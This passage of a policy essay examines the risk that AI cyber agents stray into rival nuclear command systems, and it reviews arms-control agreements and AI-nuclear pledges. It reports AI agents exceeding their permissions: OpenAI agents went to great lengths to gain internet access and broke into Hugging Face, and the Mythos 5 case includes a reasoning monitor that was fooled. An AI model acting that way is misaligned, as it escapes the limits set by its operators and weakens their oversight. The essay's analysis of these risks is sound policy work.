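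The Just Security article compares three ways an agent's operation might lead to a nuclear crisis. It ranks attacks on civilian systems such as banks and hospitals as the least worrying. Agents could make these more disruptive, but governments would still have time to calm things down. Attacks that physically damage ports or power grids are more serious, but the article argues that a state willing to order one is probably already prepared for a conventional war. Its greatest concern is intrusions into conventional military systems entangled with NC3, because the victim might suspect a disarming first strike and have too little time to check.

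That ranking is sensible, but the argument about ports and power grids assumes that somebody decided to attack them. The Hugging Face case makes it easy to imagine an agent damaging a power grid while working for a government that was not prepared for war. The victim would then be responding to an intention the government never had.

The researchers give two reasons why agents make the entangled route more dangerous. Agents reduce the cost and preparation required to attack a military system, so states are likely to attempt more attacks, each of which could hit the wrong system. People also understand agents' failures less well than those of ordinary malware. A state may therefore be too confident in its predictions of how an agent will behave, or may use an agent it does not trust because a rival is doing the same.

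How likely a state is to hit a rival's NC3 by accident depends, in their view, on how much it knows about those systems and how much risk it will accept. The United States and China have the intelligence services to work out which systems are connected to nuclear forces. States that know less are more likely to hit one by mistake. Russia knows a great deal but has tolerated a lot of collateral damage, as it did with NotPetya. Criminals and terrorists may have neither the knowledge nor any reason to be careful, and during a crisis the victim might blame a rival state for their attack.

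If this is right, a pledge between Washington and Beijing would bind two of the better-informed actors and leave out most of those likely to blunder. But an actor's knowledge helps only if its agent has it too. OpenAI, for example, knew that Hugging Face was off limits. To steer an agent away from a rival's NC3, a government might have to give it a list of systems to avoid, which would be one of the government's most closely guarded secrets. If the rival captured the agent, it could learn exactly what the government knew.

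### How small chances add up

The effect of running more operations is easy to underestimate, so an example may help. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose each operation has a 0.1% chance of touching a nuclear-linked system, and call that chance *p*. If the operations are independent, the chance of at least one contact in *n* operations is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 100 operations this comes to 9.5%, and for 1,000 it comes to 63%. The result depends heavily on the guess for *p*:

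| Chance of contact per operation | 100 operations | 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody outside government has a good basis for choosing a row, and perhaps nobody inside does either. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about 0.004%, but many of the runs searched may never have had a working internet connection. Mythos 5's rate was about 80% in the simulated incident, which Anthropic had built to reproduce the problem. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, and neither comes from a military operation.

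It is also doubtful that the operations are independent, because copies of the same agent share the same faults. Suppose the 1,000 operations run in ten batches of 100, and within each batch either every agent touches a nuclear-linked system or none does. If each batch has a 0.1% chance of making contact, the chance of any contact falls from 63% to about 1%. The average is still one contact per 1,000 operations, but contacts come a hundred at a time. A hundred simultaneous intrusions would look much more like the start of an attack to the victim than a single intrusion would.

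A contact is also much more likely than a crisis. If the victim notices only one contact in ten, the chance of at least one noticed contact in 1,000 independent operations drops to 9.5%. If only one operation in 20 happens during a serious confrontation, the chance of a noticed contact during one is about 0.5%. The one-in-20 figure may be too low, since a government would most want information about its rival during a confrontation and might send out far more agents then.

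### Whether people would do better

There is a reasonable case that AI agents might follow target restrictions more consistently than people, although people are usually assumed to be the safer choice. Just Security partly credits human operators for the fact that decades of hacking between rival states have seldom led to serious escalation, because they could pause, redirect or call off an operation. But people also make mistakes, and an agent does not get tired or try to impress a superior. Its owner can give every copy the same list of forbidden systems and correct them all at once. The owner can also keep a complete record of what each agent did and search it, which a government cannot do with its hackers' memories. Anthropic, for example, could search 481 million transcripts for signs of trouble.

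The incidents give this some support. When Anthropic re-ran Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had stated which systems were in bounds. Anthropic's newest blocking monitors, which watch an agent and can stop it mid-action, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

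Human supervision can fail badly. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle (2026) notes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the model was under direct human supervision throughout. The episode did not involve hacking, but it shows that a person's involvement is not proof that someone has checked the work.

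Other evidence points the other way. After July, Anthropic ran a test that did state which systems were in bounds but could not be solved within them. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models in these tests to go outside the limits. Another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the original Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet and went to great lengths to gain access.

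No published study seems to have compared how often people and agents violate the same restrictions when given the same targets. Without one, the most plausible guess is that a recent, well-monitored agent would be at least as good as a hurried human team at avoiding listed systems. It would probably be worse at recognising an unlisted system it should avoid, since several of these models went wrong by misjudging their situation. Many NC3 systems would be unlisted because states keep the details secret.

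Even a more careful agent could increase the overall danger if it was cheap enough to use often. If human teams run 100 operations, each with the 0.1% chance of contact used above, the chance of at least one contact is 9.5%. Agents that are ten times as careful but run 10,000 operations would raise it to 63%. To keep the risk at 9.5%, they would have to be a hundred times as careful as the human teams.

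## Earlier agreements not to interfere with warning and command systems

Since 1971, rival nuclear powers have made several promises that relate to each other's warning and command systems. None mentions AI, and the most relevant ones date from before states routinely hacked each other. They still show what governments have been willing to promise, and whether they kept their word when relations got worse.

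### A duty to report interference

The first promise came out of early US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, the Soviet negotiators asked for safeguards against unauthorised launches and for joint action against attacks by third countries, while the Americans proposed that each country tell the other about interference with its early-warning or command systems.

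In September 1971, the two countries signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which included part of the American idea. Article 3 requires each country to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". The duty applies only when the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

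Article 3 requires the victim of interference to tell the main suspect that something is wrong with the victim's warning system, but it does not forbid the interference itself. A government that complied might be admitting that its ability to detect an attack was impaired. A guilty suspect would also learn from the notice that the victim had found its operation. But a suspect that knew nothing about the problem could say so, or check whether one of its own operations had unintentionally caused it.

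Neither country is publicly known to have sent such a notice. When NORAD had a false alarm in November 1979, eight years after the agreement, Soviet leaders apparently learned of it from the American press. Washington could have argued that Article 3 did not apply, since the sensors had detected nothing and nobody seemed to have interfered with them.

Article 4 of the same agreement has a much better record. It requires each country to give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other. In 1988 the two governments expanded this in a separate agreement that requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Alberque and colleagues know of no reported disruption to these notices since then. Russia says it kept sending the notices after it stopped implementing the New START arms treaty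 in 2023, and it warned Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024.

The difference is probably that a missing launch notice is obvious as soon as the missile appears on the other side's sensors. A government that finds foreign code in its warning network and doesn't report it breaks Article 3, but nobody else may ever know.

### Leaving satellites alone

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. Each country would use its own satellites and radars, called "national technical means of verification" in the treaties, to check the other's compliance. The interim agreement, in the text published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, commits each country not to interfere with the other's verification systems or impede them through deliberate concealment. The two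 governments could raise complaints privately in a Standing Consultative Commission.

This was an actual ban, and it applied to any method of interference, so hacking a satellite would have violated it just as blinding one with a laser would. But it protected satellites and radars because they were used to verify a treaty. Some of them also provided warning of attack, since a satellite that can detect a missile test can usually detect a missile strike. The ban did not cover radio links that carry launch orders, because they are not used for verification.

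A satellite's owner can detect a malfunction more easily than it can identify the cause. In late 1975, American warning satellites picked up intense infrared radiation from the Soviet Union, and press reports suggested that Soviet lasers were blinding them. With no crisis under way, US analysts had time to investigate, and they traced the radiation to fires along broken gas pipelines.

Later treaties repeated the promise, and the last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, but the United States did not respond before it expired. Dumbacher (2026) argues in *Nukes Without Limits* that the promise had made each country confident that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems. She warns that analysts who now see interference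 with a warning satellite could suspect that an attack is under way.

Her concern is reasonable, but the earlier calculation about intrusions into NC3 applies in reverse. Without the promise, interference is likely to be more common but weaker evidence of an attack.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the most successful of these arrangements, although it does not cover warning or command systems. It followed years of collisions and mock attacks between the American and Soviet navies. In May 1968, for example, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of an American aircraft carrier, and the bomber's crew died.

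The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It requires ships to stay clear of each other and forbids them to simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. It also calls for three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, routes incident reports through naval attachés and requires an annual review, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It does not limit how many ships either navy has.

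Crews could easily see when the other side broke these rules. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Some of the improvement may have come from the general easing of tensions that had made the agreement possible.

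The outcomes of individual complaints are better evidence. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes a dispute over the USS *Harlan County*, an American ship sent to watch Soviet exercises in April 1980. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The Soviet Union had recently invaded Afghanistan, and American officials considered postponing the annual review. A legal adviser pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the delegation went to Moscow in May. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans used these meetings to complain about a pattern of harassment, the harassment stopped. The Americans had also responded to Soviet complaints by changing how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

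Alberque and colleagues suggest that the agreement survived because the two navies negotiated and ran it themselves, which kept it somewhat separate from politics. It worked less well when the governments disagreed about whether a ship had a right to be where it was. In 1988, for example, Soviet ships bumped American ships in waters off Crimea where the United States claimed a right of passage.

Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* that cyberspace has no equivalent of the high seas, because a hacker is always on somebody's network in somebody's territory. The Incidents at Sea Agreement regulates how ships behave where both navies are entitled to sail. A foreign agent has no right to be in a missile-warning network at all, so rules about how it behaves there would not address the main problem, which is its presence.

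Bahney and colleagues also thought cyber operations were unlikely to cause inadvertent nuclear escalation, partly because there was no record of one country's military hackers threatening another's strategic weapons. This argument is weaker because such an encounter would probably stay secret, and because AI agents in 2021 could not yet carry out long intrusions on their own.

### The command and control clause of 1989

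Only one of the US-Soviet agreements is expressly about interfering with command networks. The chiefs of the two armed forces signed it in Moscow in June 1989, and its text appears in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990). It defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the communications used to control a country's forces. Each side must take measures to prevent such interference, but only under these conditions:

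- It happens in peacetime.
- The forces involved are operating near each other.
- The interference could injure people or damage equipment.

The negotiators were thinking of something like a ship jamming a nearby ship's radios. The clause would not apply if an AI cyber agent run from Maryland got into a Russian warning centre and copied its data, because the agent would not be near Russian forces in any ordinary sense, the network would keep working, and nobody would be at risk of injury. The clause would fit better if the agent disabled a Russian ship's communications while an American ship was close by. The agreement also does not cover damage to satellites, because its definition of equipment includes ships, aircraft and ground hardware but excludes spacecraft.

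The procedure for stopping interference is more useful than the definition. Forces that detect interference "may inform" the side they suspect, which is weaker than the duty to do so in the 1971 agreement. An annex provides radio frequencies and standard phrases for these messages. If the suspected side finds that its own activities are the cause, it must quickly stop them. The agreement does not require the victim to prove anything or the culprit to explain its purpose.

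That would work for an agent that had strayed, if its owner found out fast enough. After Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, OpenAI took four days to realise that its own models were responsible.

Very little is public about how well the two sides have kept the 1989 clause. The agreement set up a Joint Military Commission to discuss compliance at least once a year, but unlike the naval reviews, its meetings have almost no public record. A Russia Matters essay has suggested the clause as a starting point for preventing cyber incidents.

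### Naming the protected sites

India and Pakistan agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might do the same to Pakistani enrichment plants. Mehmood (2024) recounts in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would answer such a strike by hitting nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders publicly promised restraint in 1985, and their governments put the promise in writing after three rounds of talks.

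India and Pakistan must not take, encourage or indirectly take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, each gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, the definition of an installation covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing facilities, and stores of radioactive material, but does not mention command posts or warning radars.

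The agreement has no compliance measures. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India feared it would lead to inspections. Each country has questioned whether the other's list of nuclear sites is complete. But an attack on a reactor would be hard to hide, and Mehmood finds that both countries have regularly complied, in peacetime and during conflicts. He argues that the agreement also let them protect these sites with smaller defences.

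India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear installations despite severe tensions. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, Pakistan said it could suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, ThePrint reported. The two countries fought in May. On 1 January 2026 they exchanged lists for the 35th consecutive year, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

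Mehmood rejects some critics' claim that the lists help an attacker choose targets. He is probably right about large buildings, since satellites can find most of them anyway. A list of command networks would be more sensitive, because hackers need to know which computers matter and how they connect, and coordinates do not provide that. A government might safely name a large, well-known warning radar but would be reluctant to name the data links behind it.

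The two countries have been less reliable about admitting accidents. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Alberque and colleagues report that India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still think it was deliberate.

### Promises about hacking

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on steps to prevent a misunderstood cyber incident from causing a crisis. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the main steps. The two countries' computer emergency teams would share technical information about threats. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged missile notices around the clock, would also handle messages about cyber incidents. The arrangement did not restrict hacking, even of each other's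 networks.

The working group behind these measures stopped meeting after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In October 2016 President Obama warned President Putin not to use hackers to disrupt the US election. Russia Matters says he used the leaders' hotline, while press reports at the time said the warning went over the 2013 cyber link. Either way, Obama was alleging a deliberate operation rather than clearing up a misunderstanding. The centres still use their connection to exchange missile notices, although the cooperation on cyber incidents has ended.

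The United States and China made a narrower promise in September 2015 that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for its companies' commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, including spying on military networks.

Some evidence about compliance comes from FireEye, an American security company, which counted about 60 active intrusions a month by suspected Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by mid-2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking that May, and President Xi was reorganising the armed forces. The agreement may have reinforced a change that was already happening. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking it.

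Even an observer who caught the hackers would have had trouble judging compliance, because it depended on why they took the data. The same intrusion into an aircraft manufacturer could serve a rival company or an air force. A ban on entering NC3 would be easier to judge in this respect, because the purpose of the intrusion would not matter.

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, made the broadest promise when it agreed on voluntary norms for peacetime. Under one of them, states should not conduct or knowingly support hacking that violates their international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or otherwise impairs its use "to provide services to the public".

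That wording does not clearly cover military systems. A missile-warning network protects the public but does not provide a service to it as a power grid does. The norm more plausibly covers shared equipment such as the GPS satellites, since civilians depend on it. It would still not clearly cover an agent that only copied data, because copying neither damages a system nor impairs its use.

Compliance with the norm has been poor. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' recommendations. Russian hackers cut off power to parts of Ukraine the same day. The NotPetya and Viasat attacks came later. The norm has no procedure for investigating a complaint or deciding who is right.

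### What remains in force in 2026

| Agreement | Bearing on NC3 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement on nuclear war risks | Requires notice of interference with missile warning | No end date; no known withdrawal |
| 1972 ban on interfering with means of verification | Protected some warning satellites and radars | Last treaty containing it expired in February |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | None | In force |
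| 1988 missile launch agreement | Lowers the risk of mistaking a test for an attack | In force and apparently in use |
| 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities | Covers some interference with command networks | No known withdrawal |
| 1988 India-Pakistan agreement | Does not name command or warning sites | In force; lists exchanged in January |
| 2013 US-Russian cyber measures | Channel for explaining cyber incidents | Suspended |
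| 2015 US-China understanding | None | Never formally cancelled, but disputed |
| 2015 UN norm | Doubtful | Still stands; voluntary |

Russia Matters listed the 1971 and 1989 agreements as in force in January 2020, and the US Navy issued instructions covering the 1989 agreement in 2021, but neither fact shows that officers on both sides would use the procedures today. The navies' last known annual review took place in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). However, gCaptain (2026) reported that on the day New START expired, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military channel that had been suspended since 2021.

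China is not a party to any of the US-Soviet agreements. Alberque and colleagues find that it has resisted binding measures to reduce risks with the United States, preferring vague, voluntary ones. It has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has none with the United States, although it notified Washington before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. The countries at the centre of the current proposals therefore have much less to build on than Washington and Moscow do.

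### What went with compliance

States were best at keeping promises about things the other side could see for itself. Navies could notice near-collisions without inspectors, as governments can notice missile launches. Hacking and interference are not visible in this way, and the records of the promises about them are either poor or unknown.

Regular contact seems to have helped as well. Complaints raised at the annual naval reviews led to changes in procedure, and the yearly exchange of lists gives India and Pakistan a simple way to show that their agreement still holds. A channel reserved for emergencies may go unused in one, as happened after India's accidental missile launch.

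Modest agreements also did better than ambitious ones. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. Arguments over missile defence, funding, taxes and legal liability delayed it for years, and it never opened. Meanwhile, the simpler exchange of launch notices continued.

But the successful agreements mostly restrained acts that were obviously dangerous and brought little benefit, such as ramming a ship or bombing a neighbour's reactor. Blocking an enemy's nuclear launch during a war could seem extremely valuable, as it did to most teams with an exploit in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. The naval agreement's good record is therefore only weak evidence that a government at war would keep its hackers or AI agents out of NC3.

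## What governments have said about AI and nuclear weapons

Since 2022 most nuclear-armed states have made public promises about AI and nuclear weapons, nearly all of them about human control over a state's own arsenal. No published statement, law or directive from these years appears to forbid a state from sending an AI agent into a rival's NC3, although a strained reading of one or two could partly support such a ban.

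### Promises of human control

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects those countries' statements since then. Britain promised in June 2022 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". That August, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration repeated most of this wording in its Nuclear Posture Review in October.

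These promises and later ones cover different stages of nuclear use:

| Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Informing the decision and carrying it out |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision |
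| Indian statement, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| US treaty report, May 2026 | Informing the president's decision and carrying it out |
| Russian treaty report, 2026 | No particular stage; human judgement plays "a decisive role" |

Under the promise Biden and Xi made, an AI system could assess the warning data by itself and recommend a launch, as long as a person made the final decision. The 2022 promise by the three Western powers would rule that out, at least if assessing the data counts as an action critical to informing the decision. Those governments have not published a list of critical actions, so the United States can say that its use of AI to combine early-warning data is consistent with its promise because officers look at the result.

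The Trump administration changed the American wording slightly in May 2026. The 2022 review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, while the 2026 report promises one "in all cases" for informing and executing them. Read literally, the older wording requires a person at every critical step, but the newer wording might require one only at some point in each stage. This may be only a drafting change, and the administration presented it as existing policy.

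*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states broadly agree on human control but have yet to define which actions it covers. Some states may think it enough for a person to supervise a machine and step in if necessary.

### Attempts at a wider agreement

In February 2023 the US State Department published a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other countries to endorse it. The first version included the three Western powers' promise on nuclear weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The version that other governments endorsed that November apparently omitted the promise.

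The Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), repeated the promise. Countries including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration from the next REAIM summit, in 2026. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted, on a divided vote, a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems. The resolution is a recommendation and concerns the AI that states put into their own systems.

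Russia has mostly taken a separate position. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over AI-enabled weapons "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force bears responsibility. But it opposed putting phrases like "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. The objection is fair, but Russia's own promise that human judgement will play "a decisive role" in nuclear matters is no more precise. In its 2026 report, Russia added that its highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight.

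States disagree over wording, which could obstruct a joint text. Pakistan, for example, explicitly supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

China's most detailed recent statement is in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" in order "to prevent unauthorized actions". This is broader than the promise Xi made with Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An agent that entered a foreign warning network without orders would be taking an unauthorised action in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether China would count such an agent as a weapons system.

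### What Congress has required

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 is the main American law on the subject. It makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. This protects the last stage of the process from automation. The section does not apply to a cyber agent in a Chinese command network, because such an agent would not affect how Americans carry out their president's orders.

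In June 2026, a US Senate committee proposed banning the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee left out a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

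Some of the draft's ordinary provisions would be more useful against a stray agent. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous systems, intervene and switch them to manual control. The systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records might let a government establish that its agent had entered a rival's NC3 and explain why. The provisions deal with autonomous weapons and military AI, so their effect on hacking would depend on whether the final act treated a cyber agent as either.

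The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose proposed budget for the year was two-thirds smaller than before.

### The Pentagon's rules leave out cyber agents

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its detailed rules for autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator.

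Most new kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before deployment. A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

These rules would suit AI cyber agents quite well. If an agent approved to attack a conventional military network found its route blocked, a similar rule would require it to stop and ask for instructions before trying a ground station that also relays nuclear orders. The senior officials could ask beforehand how the agent would recognise such a station.

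However, the directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted the exclusion when the directive came out. The directive also doesn't explicitly mention nuclear weapons. It binds only the Defense Department, so it would not cover a cyber agent run by the CIA even without the exclusion.

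American cyber agents may still go through other reviews. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that the United States has separately reviewed weapons under the law of war since 1974. Reviewers check whether the weapon could be used lawfully at all. An agent could pass because it has many lawful uses and still be a poor choice for a mission near a nuclear network. Secret rules on cyber operations may impose further limits.

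A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This overstates what the directive requires. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop when an operator must select and authorise specific targets. The directive allows some weapons to select and attack targets while an operator only supervises, and sets out how to approve others. A rival that relied on the official's description would think the American rules were stricter than they are.

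### The June 2026 memorandum

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on 3 September. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton treated the existing review process as current and did not describe a new one.

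No revised text appears to be public. The latest public version still excludes cyber capabilities, but the Pentagon may have changed that since, or may be about to. Trump wanted the revision to account for rapid changes in AI and to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that cyber agents were the reason for the update.

Even if the directive were extended to cyber agents, a review might clear an agent that its developer had already replaced. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a new version of an AI system can take longer than building the next one, and that small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand.

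The public text of the memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. Its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and it replaces a Biden administration memorandum and the guidance issued under it. The new memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability here means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. That would help with a closely watched agent, but correcting an agent after it had entered a missile-warning network might be too late to prevent a crisis.

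The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The government does not want a supplier to switch off a system during a war. But the rule would also prevent a developer from stopping its agent if it noticed the agent heading for a foreign nuclear network. That decision would rest with the officers running the operation, who might know less than the developer about what the agent was doing.

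Trump ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, as well as new policies on AI in national security systems and on how to test it. Any of these might restrict operations against foreign NC3. A secret restriction could keep American AI agents out of those systems, but it would not reassure China or Russia because they would not know about it.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have been talking about AI on and off since 2023. According to Fudan University, Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco that November to start a dialogue between their governments, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. The promise about nuclear decisions followed in November 2024.

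When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a new government dialogue on AI (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official US-China talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

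Xi then visited the White House. The presidents finished their two-day summit without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, but both governments published accounts of what they had discussed. Lonergan quotes from each:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting again by November 2026 | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" |
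| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Nothing quoted about a channel |
| Principle | Nothing quoted about human control | "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Misuse | Nothing quoted | The two countries can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI |

The two accounts are consistent, but the American one emphasizes procedures and the Chinese one principles. To agree on a joint text, the governments would have had to decide whether they had both promised human control or whether only China wanted to state it.

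The incident channel is the part most relevant to NC3. If a Chinese agent strayed into an American warning network, Beijing could use the channel to admit it and say it was shutting the agent down, or Washington could use it to ask about it. But the published wording leaves open what counts as an "SI incident" and whether either country must report one. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement was stricter, because it required each country to notify the other of interference with missile warning systems when there was a risk of nuclear war. Lonergan notes that the September arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival.

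China's principle of human control is not limited to nuclear weapons, so Beijing could argue that it also covers AI attacks on NC3. Even then, it would only require a human to authorise such attacks. Lonergan quotes no matching promise from the American account.

### Whether any of these texts reaches a foreign network

The strongest argument that an existing promise covers foreign NC3 rests on the wording of the 2022 paper, in which the United States, Britain and France promised human control over actions critical to informing "sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. They did not write "our sovereign decisions". An AI agent that altered the data on a Russian warning screen would be informing a Russian decision, and if no person controlled it, the three governments might seem to have broken that promise.

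That reading is grammatically possible but unlikely. The paper was a response to worries that machines would replace people inside a state's own command system, and the later American versions refer specifically to the president's decisions. Even if the three governments accepted that reading, an officer could satisfy the promise by ordering the agent to alter the data. The paper would then require only that a human authorise the action, and it binds only three countries, which do not include China or Russia.

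None of the other texts comes closer to a pledge to keep AI cyber agents out of NC3. The Chinese white paper might require a person to control a cyber agent but would not require that person to keep it out of NC3. The Biden-Xi promise and Section 1638 concern nuclear use itself. The Pentagon's directive regulates autonomous attacks in some detail but does not cover attacks inside computer networks.

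These promises also would not stop a foreign agent from corrupting the data used to train a rival's decision-support systems. Su and colleagues warn that this could skew the systems' advice.

Su and colleagues list AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons that target NC3 as one of three main ways AI could upset nuclear deterrence. They say such weapons could also help states with limited technology, including some without nuclear weapons. Most of the official promises would hardly apply to states without nuclear weapons, since they have no nuclear decisions to keep under human control.

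The term NC3 could cause misunderstandings if governments tried to close the gap. Su and colleagues report that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, whereas the American definition covers the whole infrastructure. A Chinese official who promised to keep AI agents out of "NC3" might therefore mean a much smaller set of targets than an American official would. The American definition clearly includes early-warning radars, for instance, but the Chinese one might not.

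Few leaders would want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war, so they give up little by promising to keep that decision for themselves. A promise to stay out of a rival's NC3 would require them to give up much more.

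## What a pledge to exclude AI cyber agents would have to say

No government appears to have published a draft of such a pledge, so the available wording comes from outside experts. Their proposals sound similar, but small differences in the verbs would substantially change which operations the pledge forbids.

### Starting an attack and steering it

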